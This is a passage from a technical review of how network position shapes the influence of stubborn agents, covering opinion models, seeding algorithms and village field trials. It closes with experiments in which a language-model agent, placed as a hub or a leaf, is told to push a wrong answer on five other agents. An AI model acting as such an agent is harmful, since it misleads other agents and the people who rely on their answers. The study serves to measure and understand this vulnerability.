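| A and B | 6.75 | 32% |
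| A and C | 7.20 | 30% |
| B and C | 7.50 | 28% |

The voters have no priors, so the columns differ in more than the seeding. But overlap causes no loss in the last column mainly because a seeded node does not stop a random walk. The walk can pass through A and end at B, and only the node where it ends at the target time matters, so the contributions of A and B add up.

Gionis and colleagues also consider a campaign that changes people's priors without fixing their expressed opinions. If links are undirected and everyone gives their prior the same weight, the total of expressed opinions equals the total of priors, whatever the shape of the network. The best campaign is then to persuade the k people with the lowest priors, wherever they are in the network. Position matters in this model only when someone's expressed opinion is fixed.

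Yildiz and colleagues (2013) also used the voter model but kept the chosen voters stubborn. Hunter and Zaman group this work with algorithms that generally rely on submodularity and greedy choice.

Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, instead add one new stubborn agent to the averaging model and choose k ordinary users to follow it. These users remain open to persuasion, so k is the number of users who follow the agent, not the number of stubborn agents. A targeted hub keeps its other sources, which dilute the agent's influence, and this is one reason some models favour targets with few links.

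The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy choice again holds for the average opinion, but Hunter and Zaman prove that it does not hold for every objective. The number of people whose opinion exceeds a threshold is not always submodular. Neither is the variance of opinions, which can rise and then fall as the agent gains listeners.

A line of 50 ordinary agents between a stubborn agent at 0 and another at 1 shows how far the aim of moving agents above 0.5 can differ from the aim of raising the average. At the start, 25 of the 50 are above 0.5. If a new stubborn agent at 1 gains one listener, the ordinary agent next to the rival at 0, all 50 end up above 0.5. Raising the average from 0.50 to 0.99 takes nine listeners.

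### Making the calculation fast enough

At every step, the greedy algorithm must recalculate the settled opinions for each candidate. According to Hunter and Zaman, one calculation can take more than a second in a network of hundreds of thousands of nodes, so a single greedy step can take days. They therefore calculate every node's harmonic influence once, at the start, and let the greedy algorithm consider only the highest-ranked nodes. By their formulas, choosing 100 targets among 100,000 people takes about 10 million calculations without a shortlist and about 300,000 with a shortlist of 1,000, including the two thirds used for the harmonic influence scores. The shortlist may leave out good candidates, so the 63 per cent guarantee no longer strictly applies.

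Vassio and colleagues calculate harmonic influence with much less work by letting neighbouring nodes exchange numbers, a method called message passing. In a network without loops, removing the link between i and j leaves i with a branch of its own. Node i sends j two numbers about that branch. One is $W^{i\to j}$, the opinion at which i would settle if j were fixed at 1. The other is $H^{i\to j}$, the total opinion in the branch if i itself were fixed at 1. When all links are equally strong, an ordinary node works them out from the messages of its other neighbours k:

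$$W^{i\to j} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq j}\left(1-W^{k\to i}\right)}, \qquad H^{i\to j} = 1+\sum_{k\neq j} W^{k\to i}H^{k\to i}$$

An ordinary leaf has no other neighbours, so it sends 1 for both $W$ and $H$. A rival fixed at 0 sends 0 for both. Once node $i$ has received messages from all its neighbours $k$, it adds up the products $W^{k\to i}H^{k\to i}$ and adds 1 for itself to get its total harmonic influence.

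In the earlier star with ten leaves and a rival on one of them, the hub receives nine pairs of ones and one pair of zeros, so its total is 10. The hub sends each ordinary leaf W = 1/2, because the rival is the only other neighbour that lowers this value, and H = 9, which counts the hub and the eight other ordinary leaves. An ordinary leaf's total is 1 + 9/2, or 5.5. Dividing these totals by the eleven agents gives 0.91 and 0.5, as before.

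The message passing takes at most as many rounds as there are steps between the two most distant nodes, and no node needs information about the whole network. If the maximum degree is bounded, the total computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Vassio and colleagues contrast this with a centralised method by Yildiz and colleagues, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of ordinary nodes.

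In a network with loops, a message can return to its sender, which then counts some nodes more than once. Vassio and colleagues prove that the messages still converge if all links are equally strong and all ordinary nodes have the same degree, though not always to the correct values. In simulations on two random networks of 500 nodes, one sparse and one dense, the method found the best node in both, and its ranking was off by fewer than three places per node on average. Eigenvector centrality was off by 18.7 places in the sparse network and 9.1 in the dense one. After one round, the method gives each node's degree, so comparing this with later rounds shows how much degree alone leaves out. Too many rounds make the scores worse again because the double counting builds up.

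The method places only one agent. But $R_j$ in the gain formula is a form of harmonic influence, so the same message passing could compute it at each greedy step if every previously placed agent sent zeros.

### Tests on networks of real people

Using random priors, Gionis and colleagues compared their algorithms on three small networks: a karate club, a group of 62 dolphins, and the characters of *Les Misérables*. Greedy selection did best, but picking the nodes with the most links came close.

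They also tested faster heuristics on two large co-authorship networks. In the smaller one, with 45,329 authors, a random-walk heuristic that favours well-connected people with low priors clearly beat choosing people by degree. In the larger one, with 635,585 authors, the two methods performed almost identically because the best-connected authors already had low priors. Choosing by degree can therefore work well when the hubs are people who still need persuading.

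Hunter and Zaman ran their greedy algorithm, with a shortlist of 1,000 candidates, on two networks of Twitter users. One had 104,755 people who discussed Brexit, with 18.5 million follower links, and the other had 40,456 people who discussed the Gilets Jaunes protests in France, with 2.3 million links. A neural network scored the opinions in people's tweets, and the researchers classed anyone with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.9 as stubborn. That left about 81,000 persuadable users in the first network and 38,500 in the second. The researchers added one stubborn agent to each network, and it posted at the average rate.

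Greedy choice raised the average opinion most in both networks, followed by harmonic influence, then follower count, then posting rate. Hunter and Zaman plot the gains over follower count as curves but give no numbers. The average rose quickly over roughly the first hundred targets and more slowly after that.

With 100 targets, greedy choice moved 1,197 users above 0.5 in the Brexit network (about 1.5 per cent of the persuadable users) and 403 in the Gilets Jaunes network (about 1 per cent). In the Gilets Jaunes network, ranking users by harmonic influence eventually moved as many users above 0.5 as greedy choice did.

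These tests use real follower links and posting rates, but the shifts in opinion are calculated, since no agent posted anything to these users. Hunter and Zaman report that the model predicts users' existing opinions with good accuracy, which supports its use but does not show how people would respond to a new stubborn account. The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the averaging rule used to produce it.

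## Models in which hubs are the wrong place to intervene

In several models, the best nodes to target have few links, even though a stubborn hub has the largest influence share in the theorems. Most of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish occupying a hub from trying to persuade it. A stubborn agent that occupies a hub influences everyone who listens to the hub, whereas one that tries to persuade the hub from outside must compete with everyone else the hub listens to.

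In simulations, stubborn agents mostly have more influence when they occupy hubs. *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* (2024) places up to 16 zealots, or stubborn agents, in a network where some nodes have far more links than others, on nodes that range from 8 links to 60 or more. Fewer zealots can produce the same outcome when they sit on nodes with more links. In some conditions, though, the population splits almost evenly regardless of how many zealots there are and where they sit.

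Hubs can matter even more when people choose whom to listen to. In *Zealotry Effects on Opinion Dynamics in the Adaptive Voter Model* (Klamser and Wiedermann, 2016), voters can rewire their links as well as change their opinions. If rewiring is rare, a few zealots with ordinary degree can spread their opinion to the whole network. Above a certain rate of rewiring, the network tends to fragment, and zealots then need more links than ordinary voters to spread their opinion efficiently.

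### Copying and pushing

Whether a high degree helps also depends on who starts the exchange. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) compares the voter model, in which agents copy their neighbours, with the closely related invasion process, in which a randomly chosen agent pushes its opinion onto a random neighbour. Neither model has stubborn agents, so a finite group eventually agrees by chance, and we can ask how likely one agent's initial opinion is to win.

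Suppose only the hub of the ten-leaf star holds opinion 1. In the voter model, a leaf always copies the hub when its turn comes, but the hub copies any particular leaf only one time in ten. When the two disagree, the leaf is therefore ten times as likely to change. We can cancel this imbalance by weighting agents by degree, as in plain averaging, with 10 for the hub and 1 for each leaf. The weighted share of opinion 1 then stays the same on average at every step. It must end at either 0 or 1, so its starting value is the probability that opinion 1 wins:

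$$P_{\text{voter}} = \frac{10}{10 + 10\times 1} = 0.5$$

In the invasion process, a leaf always pushes its opinion onto the hub, while the hub reaches any particular leaf only one time in ten. The hub is now the one that changes ten times as often, so it gets a weight of 1/10:

$$P_{\text{invasion}} = \frac{1/10}{1/10 + 10\times 1} = \frac{1}{101} \approx 0.01$$

In a star network with ten leaves, a view that starts at a single leaf wins with probability 0.05 in the voter model and about 0.10 in the invasion process. With a hundred leaves, a view that starts at the hub still wins with probability 0.5 in the voter model, but only about 0.0001 in the invasion process.

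For any connected network, Sood and colleagues weight each node by its degree k in the voter model, where agents copy a neighbour's opinion, and by 1/k in the invasion process, where agents push their opinion onto a neighbour. Under some approximations, a newcomer's chance of winning remains proportional to its node's weight when its view has a slight advantage over the old one. Antal, Redner and Sood explain why in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*. In the voter model, others are likely to ask a well-connected agent for its opinion before it asks any of them. In the invasion process, a neighbour is likely to overwrite a well-connected agent's opinion before the agent can pass it on.

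A stubborn agent never changes its opinion, so if the hub is the only stubborn agent, its opinion eventually spreads to everyone under both rules. In the ten-leaf star, this takes about three rounds on average if the leaves copy the hub, and about 29 if the hub pushes its opinion to one leaf at a time. A round is eleven turns, or one per agent on average.

Pushing can still put a stubborn hub at a disadvantage against a rival. Suppose an ordinary agent's only neighbours are a stubborn hub with opinion 1 and ten links, and a stubborn agent with opinion 0 and no other links. Under copying, the ordinary agent holds each opinion half the time. Under pushing, the rival reaches it ten times as often as the hub, so it holds the hub's opinion only one eleventh of the time.

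This disadvantage comes from the limit of one recipient per turn. An orchestrator that sends the same message to all its workers at once doesn't have this limit. A document doesn't have it either, because agents copy from it when they retrieve it.

### People who drift back

Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Resisting Influence*, study persuasion when people tend to return to a native opinion. A controller outside the network always holds opinion 1 and can link to a limited number of agents. When an agent updates, it copies a random source with probability 1 − q and takes its native opinion, 0, with probability q. The controller is one of the agent's sources if they are linked.

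Brede and colleagues searched for the best targets in networks of 1,000 agents with a few large hubs. The best targets were the nodes with the most links when the drift q was weak, and those with the fewest when it was strong. As q increased between these extremes, the best set gradually included more low-degree nodes and then abruptly dropped the largest hubs.

The star shows both effects at work. An agent's long-run probability of holding opinion 1 is 1 − q times the average among its sources, which is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with every prior at 0 and a susceptibility of 1 − q. If the controller links to the hub of a star with k leaves, the hub and its leaves settle at

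$$u_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1-q}{1+kq(2-q)}, \qquad u_{\text{leaf}} = (1-q)\,u_{\text{hub}}$$

The table shows the average percentage of the eleven agents in the ten-leaf star who hold opinion 1 in the long run, under the same rules. In the two "persuade" columns the controller has a single link, and in the two "occupy" columns a stubborn agent replaces the hub or a leaf.

| Drift q | Persuade the hub | Persuade a leaf | Occupy the hub | Occupy a leaf |
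|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.8 | 71.8 | 99.1 | 84.7 |
| 0.1 | 28.2 | 19.3 | 90.9 | 36.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 54.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 27.3 | 9.6 |

At q = 0.8, a leaf linked to the controller holds opinion 1 about 10 per cent of the time, because it gives the controller half its attention but copies on only a fifth of its turns. If the controller is linked to the hub instead, the hub gives it one eleventh of its attention and holds opinion 1 less than 2 per cent of the time. The hub can pass the opinion to ten leaves, but each holds it only a fifth as often as the hub does, so their combined contribution doesn't make up for the hub's lower rate. With weak drift, the leaves hold opinion 1 almost as often as the hub, so the hub's central position matters more. In very large stars, the better place to link the controller switches from the hub to a leaf as q rises past 1/2.

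Even under strong drift, an agent that can occupy a position still does better at the hub. At q = 0.8, the average is almost three times as high with the agent at the hub as at a leaf. A stubborn leaf has almost no effect on anyone else, because the stubborn agent itself accounts for 9.1 of the 9.6 per cent in the last column.

*Resisting Influence* shows that the drift is equivalent to a rival that always holds opinion 0 and influences every agent. The rival's pull on an agent is q/(1 − q) times the combined pull of the agent's other sources. At q = 0.5 the two pulls are equal, so if an agent has a hundred other sources, the rival has as much pull as a hundred links, while the controller has only one link to that agent.

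The controller should switch from hubs to low-degree nodes at a weaker drift if hubs link mainly to other hubs, because those neighbours are hard to persuade too and pull the targeted hubs back to 0. If hubs link mainly to low-degree nodes, they remain the best targets up to a stronger drift.

The case for low-degree targets is strongest where the controller can achieve little anyway. In one example with 100 agents and ten well-chosen targets, the average opinion was 0.72 at q = 0.01 and 0.034 at q = 0.5. Under strong drift, careful placement could still improve on random placement by up to 40 per cent, but the absolute gain was small.

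### Small and large budgets

In the drift model, a link from the controller has a fixed strength. In *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020), the controller can divide a budget freely, giving some agents strong links and others weak ones or none. Some agents are biased against the controller's opinion and, with a set probability, refuse to copy it. The paper calls these agents zealots, although they can change their opinion.

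The best target can shift from low-degree agents to hubs as a controller's budget grows. Suppose one agent has a single neighbour and another, the hub, has nine. One unit of influence on the first agent captures half of its attention. A second unit raises this share to two thirds, and a third unit raises it to three quarters, a gain of only 8 percentage points. The first unit placed on the hub captures 10 per cent of its attention. A controller with one unit therefore gets more attention from the low-degree agent, but a third unit gains more on the hub, even before we count the hub's larger audience.

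Romero Moreno and colleagues study networks with a few large hubs, in which a random 20 per cent of agents are biased. They find that the best allocation gives more of the budget to agents with more links when the budget is large or the bias is weak, and to agents with fewer links when the budget is small or the bias is strong.

With a fixed budget of about a quarter of a link per agent, the controller's preferred targets change as bias increases. When biased agents refuse 30 per cent of the time, it gives hubs the most influence among both biased and unbiased agents. At 50 per cent, it gives biased hubs nothing but still favours hubs among unbiased agents. At 90 per cent, it ignores all biased agents and the unbiased hubs, and spends its budget on unbiased agents with few links. With a larger budget, these changes happen at higher levels of bias.

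In a very large group where everyone hears everyone, the switch from favouring biased agents to favouring unbiased ones has an exact formula. If a fraction ρ of the agents is biased, it comes at a refusal probability of

$$q^* = 1-\left(\frac{1}{1+a/\rho}\right)^2$$

where a is the average strength of the controller's links, as a fraction of the combined strength of an agent's other links. With ρ = 0.2, the switch comes at 0.36 if a is 0.05 and at 0.75 if a is 0.2. Everyone has the same degree here, so budget changes the best targets even without hubs. Hubs are one more group that is hard to persuade, and they become worthwhile when the budget is large enough.

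### When one contact is not enough

In the models so far, a single source can be enough to change someone's opinion. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) study complex contagions, which are behaviours that people adopt only after contact with two or more adopters. Repeated contact with the same adopter counts only once.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may wait for a second source. Adopting an innovation or joining a strike may be worthwhile only once others have done so. A surprising story is more credible when several people tell it. An unusual fashion seems more legitimate when friends wear it. Excitement can also build in a crowd.

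A single stubborn hub cannot start a contagion if everyone else needs two sources before adopting a claim. In a star network, each leaf's only source is the hub, so the leaves never adopt its claims, true or false.

A slightly larger network shows how peripheral positions can be better places to intervene than hubs. Suppose 100 people form a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. A hub outside the ring is linked to every tenth person, so the hub has ten links, those ten people have five each, and everyone else has four. Everyone adopts once two of their contacts have adopted, and we can make two agents stubborn adopters.

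If we choose by degree, we pick the hub and one of its ten neighbours. Nobody else adopts, because no other person is linked to both. If we instead pick two people next to each other on the ring, neither linked to the hub, the people on either side of the pair are linked to both and adopt. The next person along now has two adopters nearby, and the behaviour spreads around the whole ring. The hub adopts once two of its neighbours have.

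Occupying the hub can still work if the second agent sits next to one of the hub's neighbours on the ring. That neighbour then hears both stubborn agents and adopts, and the behaviour spreads from there. Choosing by degree failed because no one listened to both of the agents it picked. The greedy algorithm can fail in a similar way, because when people have fixed thresholds, an added agent can have more effect than the one before it.

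Long links between distant groups have a related weakness. A single link can carry a rumour that people believe on first hearing, but it gives the person at the far end only one source. Centola and Macy therefore argue that complex contagions depend mainly on the width of the bridges between groups, meaning how many links can reinforce each other. The chapter *Complex contagions* (2022) explains that clusters of strong ties naturally form wide bridges. In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, Guilbeault and Centola (2021) find that the usual centrality measures often pick the wrong people to start such a contagion, and propose complex centrality, a measure based on paths that can carry reinforcement.

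The case for clustering weakens if people sometimes adopt after a single contact. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long links speed up the spread again in that case. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) give each contact a chance of causing adoption that rises once the threshold is met. They compare clustered rings with random networks in which everyone has the same number of links.

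If everyone has six links and three connected people adopt first, a random network exposes 14 others in the first step, while a clustered ring exposes only six. More of those six hear from several adopters, so each is more likely to adopt. Wan and colleagues found that even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks outperformed random ones by 5 per cent in only 22 per cent of the parameter combinations. This weakens the general case for clustering, but they compared whole networks without hubs, so their results do not show where a stubborn agent should sit in a network that has them. Field trials are needed to measure how often people need several contacts before they adopt.

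When spread depends on several contacts, the timing of persuading a hub also matters. Alshamsi, Pinheiro and Hidalgo (2017), in *Optimal diversification strategies in the networks of related products*, study networks of 1,000 nodes with ten hubs, where a node becomes easier to activate as more of its neighbours become active. In one setting, the best time to target the hubs is after 10 to 15 per cent of the peripheral nodes have become active, and targeting them much earlier works poorly. The best time comes later when activation depends more strongly on active neighbours.

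### Driver nodes

A well-known result from network control also appears to count against hubs. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) look for the smallest set of nodes that must receive their own outside signals to steer a network into any chosen state. They find that these nodes, which they call driver nodes, tend not to be hubs.

Steering a network into any state means being able to set each node to any value. In the ten-leaf star, a signal sent through the hub affects identical leaves in the same way, so it cannot bring one leaf to 0.2 and another to 0.8. Full control requires separate signals to nine of the ten leaves, which can then steer the hub and the last leaf indirectly. A stubborn agent aims only to bring everyone to the same opinion, and a single node can be enough for that. We therefore cannot use a list of driver nodes to find where a stubborn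 agent has the most influence.

### When hubs win

In these models, a hub is usually the better position or target under the following conditions:

- The stubborn agent occupies the hub, and rivals do not make a smaller junction more valuable.
- Listeners copy from the hub, or it can reach many of them at once.
- If an outsider has to persuade the hub, people drift back only weakly, and the outsider has enough time and a large enough budget.
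- One source is enough to change a listener's opinion, or the hub's listeners also hear a second source that agrees with it.

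## Field trials that seeded messages with central people

Field trials can test whether a central position matters. Researchers give a few people in each village, called seeds, a message or product and ask them to pass it on. They randomly assign villages to different ways of choosing the seeds, then compare how far it spreads. Unlike stubborn agents, seeds can change their minds, so seeding a hub is closer to persuading the person there than to putting a stubborn agent in that position.

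### Passing on news

*Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in 213 villages in Karnataka, India. The message was that anyone who called a free number would win a mobile phone or cash. Each caller's chances were the same however many people called, so nobody had a reason to keep the news quiet. The researchers told three or five households in each village and counted how many households called.

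The seeds were randomly chosen villagers in 71 villages, village elders in another 71, and "gossips" in the remaining 71. Gossips were people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news. The average number of calls was 8.1 with random seeds, 6.9 with elders and 11.7 with gossips.

The advantage of gossips over random seeds is uncertain. The estimated difference is 3.65 calls (p = 0.19), so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. A few villages can shift the averages a lot, because the median village made three calls while one in twenty made about 39 or more.

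Random selection sometimes picked a gossip, so Banerjee and colleagues also compared villages where at least one seed was a gossip with villages where none was, which gave a clearer result. They adjusted for the number of gossips in each village, since a village with more of them was more likely to have one selected. Reaching at least one gossip added 3.79 calls to a base of 5.8, an increase of 65 per cent (p = 0.04).

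These estimates exclude one village where people made 106 calls after a seed put up posters. The seed was a gossip but was not central in the network. Someone on the edge of a network can therefore reach a large audience by broadcasting.

The trial only partly supports the idea that gossips are effective because of their position in the network. Banerjee and colleagues measure position by diffusion centrality, the expected number of times that villagers hear news from a given person within a limited number of rounds of conversation. They mapped the networks of 69 villages where seeds were chosen at random. In those villages, reaching at least one person with high diffusion centrality added 5.18 calls, and reaching a gossip added 6.65. When they analyzed both measures together, the estimate for gossips fell only slightly, though it was imprecise. Villagers may have named people who were talkative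 or respected as well as central.

### Changing behaviour

A free phone call takes little persuasion. Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, studied products that ask more of people: multivitamins, and chlorine for purifying water. Their trial covered 32 villages in Honduras with 5,773 participants. For each product, they assigned nine villages to each of three ways of choosing seeds, who made up 5 per cent of the villagers:

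- Random villagers.
- The villagers whom most others named as a spouse, sibling or friend.
- One randomly chosen friend of each person in a random sample.

Choosing nominated friends as seeds finds well-connected people without a map of the network. It relies on the friendship paradox. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because popular people appear on many lists of friends. In this trial, 1.4 times as many villagers named the nominated friends as named the random seeds, and 2.2 times as many named the best-connected seeds.

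Each seed received the product and four tickets to give to people outside their household, who could redeem them for the same product at a local shop. Villagers redeemed 74.3 per cent of the vitamin tickets when the seeds were nominated friends, 66.2 per cent when they were random and 61.0 per cent when they were the best-connected people. Using nominated friends as seeds therefore raised redemption by 12.2 per cent relative to random seeds (95 per cent confidence interval 6.9 to 17.9 per cent). The best-connected seeds did worse than random ones for vitamins and no better for the other product.

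This interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if each ticket were an independent observation. Tickets from the same village are related, and only nine villages used each method.

The tickets also gave hubs little chance to benefit from their larger audience. Each seed had four tickets, and each ticket could bring in one person, who then received four more to hand out, so a seed could lead to at most twenty redemptions. Someone with thirty friends had no more tickets than someone with five. The trial therefore mostly measured whether people used the tickets they received.

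Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, reanalysed the data to test whether network structure could explain the poor result for hubs. Among the nine villages where the best-connected people received chlorine, redemption was lower where social ties were more concentrated around a few people. For vitamins the relationship was slightly positive, mainly because of one village. Hsiao and Christakis suggest that people needed more encouragement from others to use chlorine, and that concentrated networks offer less of it because the people around a hub have few ties to each other. But network structure was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the villages could also explain the pattern.

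They also simulated networks of 100 people with seven contacts on average. People adopted once 15 per cent of their contacts had, so someone with seven contacts needed two of them to adopt first. When the ten best-connected people were seeded, everyone adopted in a network with random links, but only slightly more than half of people did in a network with highly concentrated links.

A larger Honduran trial followed in 176 villages. It tested ways of choosing seeds for a 22-month programme of health education, and Shakya, Stafford and colleagues (2017) published its protocol in *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*. Hsiao and Christakis report that Airoldi and Christakis (2024) found that friend nomination again worked without a full map of the network.

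Other trials with popular people have had mixed results. Hsiao and Christakis count an anti-smoking programme in schools among the successes and an HIV-prevention trial among those where opinion leaders did no better than other people.

### Two central farmers or one

In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues taught two farmers in each of 200 villages in Malawi to grow maize in shallow pits that hold water, a method called pit planting. Hardly anyone in these villages used it beforehand, and it raised the trained farmers' yields by an estimated 44 per cent.

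Government agricultural advisers chose both farmers as they normally would in 50 villages. The researchers chose them in the other 150, using three methods with 50 villages each. The first method picked the pair that would work best if most farmers need to know two informed people before they adopt, which usually meant two central farmers. The second picked the pair that would work best if one informed contact is enough, which usually meant one central farmer and one on the edge of the network. The third was the same as the first, except that it used the distance between homes as a cheap substitute for network data.

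The table gives the average number of contacts of each seed and the share of villages in which at least one farmer other than the seeds had adopted pit planting. For the researchers' three methods, it gives the difference from the advisers' choice in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way.

| How the pair was chosen | Contacts of the two seeds | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Villages with another adopter, year 3 |
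|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' choice | 13.3 and 9.8 | 42% | 54% |
| Two central farmers | 17.5 and 13.4 | +25 (9) | +30 (10) |
| One central, one peripheral | 16.6 and 6.7 | +16 (10) | +19 (11) |
| Chosen by distance | 9.5 and 6.3 | +11 (10) | +19 (11) |

Two central seeds were clearly better at starting adoption than the seeds the advisers chose. The trial does not clearly show that they were better than one central and one peripheral seed, since a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24 in year 3). Centrality cannot explain every result, because the seeds chosen by distance had fewer contacts than the advisers' seeds, but their villages seem to have done somewhat better.

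Few farmers adopted pit planting under any method. By the third year, when the data covered only 141 villages, 7.5 per cent of the other farmers had adopted it in villages where advisers chose the seeds. The rate was 3.6 points higher in villages with two central seeds, but the standard error was 2.6 points, so this is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

Beaman and colleagues cite the first Honduran trial as evidence that central seeds speed up adoption. In that trial, nominated friends, who were moderately well connected, sped up adoption, but the best-connected people did not. The Malawi trial didn't include random seeds, so it cannot show how much better central farmers are as seeds than farmers chosen at random.

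### A few more random seeds

Finding central people costs money, even where seeding them works better. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018) cites an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi argue that seeding a few more people at random may be cheaper than doing a survey.

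Their argument uses the independent cascade model, with its one attempt per neighbour. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time in a star with a very large number of leaves, n. If the seed is the hub, about n/2 people hear the news. A random seed is almost certainly a leaf, and informs the hub half the time. With x random seeds, the hub stays uninformed only if all x attempts fail, so the expected number who hear the news is about

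$$\frac{n}{2}\left(1-\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^x\right)$$

One random seed therefore reaches half as many people as the hub on average, and six reach 98 per cent as many. Hubs have many neighbours, so random seeds are likely to include some of those neighbours. The same reasoning applies in less extreme networks. In simulations with a model fitted to Indian village data, eleven random seeds did nearly as well as ten central ones. In networks of Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones.

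In the 2025 version of their paper, Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that either a few more random seeds spread the news further than the best-chosen seeds do, or even the best-chosen seeds don't spread it far. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019), which compares two seeds with ten, adds that network data are less useful when there are already many seeds.

Beaman and colleagues say the argument requires that one contact be enough for adoption, that people talk often, and that the process have enough time. They believe the Malawi trial did not meet the first condition. Farmers seem to have talked about pit planting often enough for it to spread if one contact had been sufficient, but in about 45 per cent of the villages where advisers chose the seeds, nobody other than the seeds had adopted it after three years. Farmers who knew both seeds were also more likely to adopt than farmers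 in similar positions who knew only one.

Akbarpour and colleagues interpret an earlier version of the Malawi results differently. They point out that pit planting hardly spread beyond the seeds, and in their theory careful targeting can outperform random seeding when spread is very limited. The trial cannot settle this disagreement because every village had two seeds and none had randomly chosen ones.

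In the Indian trial, the number of calls did not differ significantly between three seeds and five. This is consistent with the argument, because in the star example, going from three random seeds to five raises the expected spread only from 88 to 97 per cent of the spread from seeding the hub. Calls varied too much between villages for the trial to detect such a small gain reliably.

Both sides agree that random seeds do worse when people need several contacts, because they rarely share neighbours. In simulations of this kind of spread, *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) finds that seeding based on network structure achieves about 80 per cent of the best possible spread, compared with about 50 per cent for random seeding.

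The argument also assumes that people who have heard the news stay informed and that no rival tries to change their minds. Suppose instead that a star has 100 leaves, one of which is a stubborn rival fixed at 0, and everyone else follows the plain averaging rule. If we seed six other leaves with opinion 1 but leave them open to persuasion, the rival eventually brings the whole group to 0. If we make those six leaves stubborn, the group's average settles at 6/7, or about 0.86. A single stubborn agent at the hub would bring it to 0.99, so extra agents only partly make up for a poor position in a lasting contest. If the rival holds the hub, six stubborn leaves persuade nobody else.

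### Persuaded seeds and stubborn agents

The people chosen as seeds in these trials were far from stubborn. In Malawi, only 30 per cent of the trained farmers used pit planting in the first year, although the researchers offered them a gift worth $8 for doing so. Neighbours who watched the other 70 per cent could reasonably have concluded that the method wasn't worth the effort. In India, the seeds passed on a simple fact and didn't have to defend an opinion.

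Central people may also be harder to recruit. Hsiao and Christakis cite several studies in which central people were slow to adopt new ideas, perhaps because their many contacts expect them to carry on as before. A hub who ignores the message won't spread it, so a weak result from seeding hubs doesn't show that a committed hub would have little influence.

The researchers also had incomplete maps of who influences whom. The Malawi team surveyed at least one person in more than 80 per cent of households. Kim and colleagues reached between 79.5 and 96.8 per cent of adults in each village, but asked only about spouses, siblings and friends, so a shopkeeper whom everyone talks to could look peripheral. Errors like this tend to hide the advantage of real hubs.

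The trials could not move the same person to a different place in the network, so central and peripheral seeds were different people, and a person may have many contacts because others already find them persuasive. None of the trials assigned someone who would never change their mind to a random position, or set seeds against a rival who kept repeating the opposite message.

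## Experiments with small groups of language models and their orchestrators

Researchers can instruct a language model to hold on to its answer, place it at any position in a group, and repeat the discussion with only that position changed. This comparison was not possible in the field trials. Abedini and colleagues made it with groups of six agents.

### One stubborn agent in a group of six

The experiment used six language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B, the smallest. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions. Half came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning and gives each question one right answer and four plausible wrong ones. The other half came from ToolBench, where an agent has to pick the software tool that suits a request. In this version, the agent saw only the tools' names.

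Every agent first answered alone and gave a probability for each option. In each of the ten discussion rounds that followed, all the agents read their neighbours' latest messages at the same time, then gave a new answer and new probabilities. Five ordinary agents tried to find the right answer, and the sixth had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong one throughout.

Abedini and colleagues placed the stubborn agent at the hub of a star, at a leaf of a star, or in a fully connected group, and varied how stubborn and persuasive the ordinary agents were. The stubborn agent's average success rate was 65 per cent at the hub, 33 per cent in the fully connected group and 24 per cent at a leaf. The closed-form influence shares predict this order, which held across the different models.

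The stubborn agent had five listeners both as the hub of the star and as a member of the fully connected group, so the number of listeners cannot explain why it did so much better as the hub. In the fully connected group, each ordinary agent also read messages from four other ordinary agents, while each leaf in the star read only the hub's messages.

Moving the stubborn agent from a leaf to a fully connected group increased its direct listeners from one to five but raised its success rate by only 9 percentage points. Moving it from there to the hub of a star added no listeners but raised the rate by another 32 points. At least in groups of this size, being its listeners' only source therefore seems to matter more than having many listeners. A cleaner test would keep the stubborn hub and give each leaf a second source.

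### What the success rate counts

The success rate covers only questions that all the ordinary agents answered correctly in the final round when no stubborn agent took part. On these questions, it counts how often an ordinary agent had the right answer before the discussion and a wrong one at the end:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{switches from right to wrong}}{\text{ordinary agents}\times\text{questions}}$$

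With five ordinary agents and 80 such questions, for example, there are 400 possible switches, and a success rate of 65 per cent means 260 of them happened. Leaving out the other questions helps separate the stubborn agent's effect from mistakes the group would have made anyway.

A switch from the right answer to any wrong answer counts, even if the stubborn agent defended a different wrong answer. An agent that starts with a wrong answer can never add a switch, but the formula still counts it as an ordinary agent, which lowers the rate a little. Switches from wrong to right do not count, so the experiment cannot show whether a stubborn hub that defends the right answer would help a group as much as this one harmed it.

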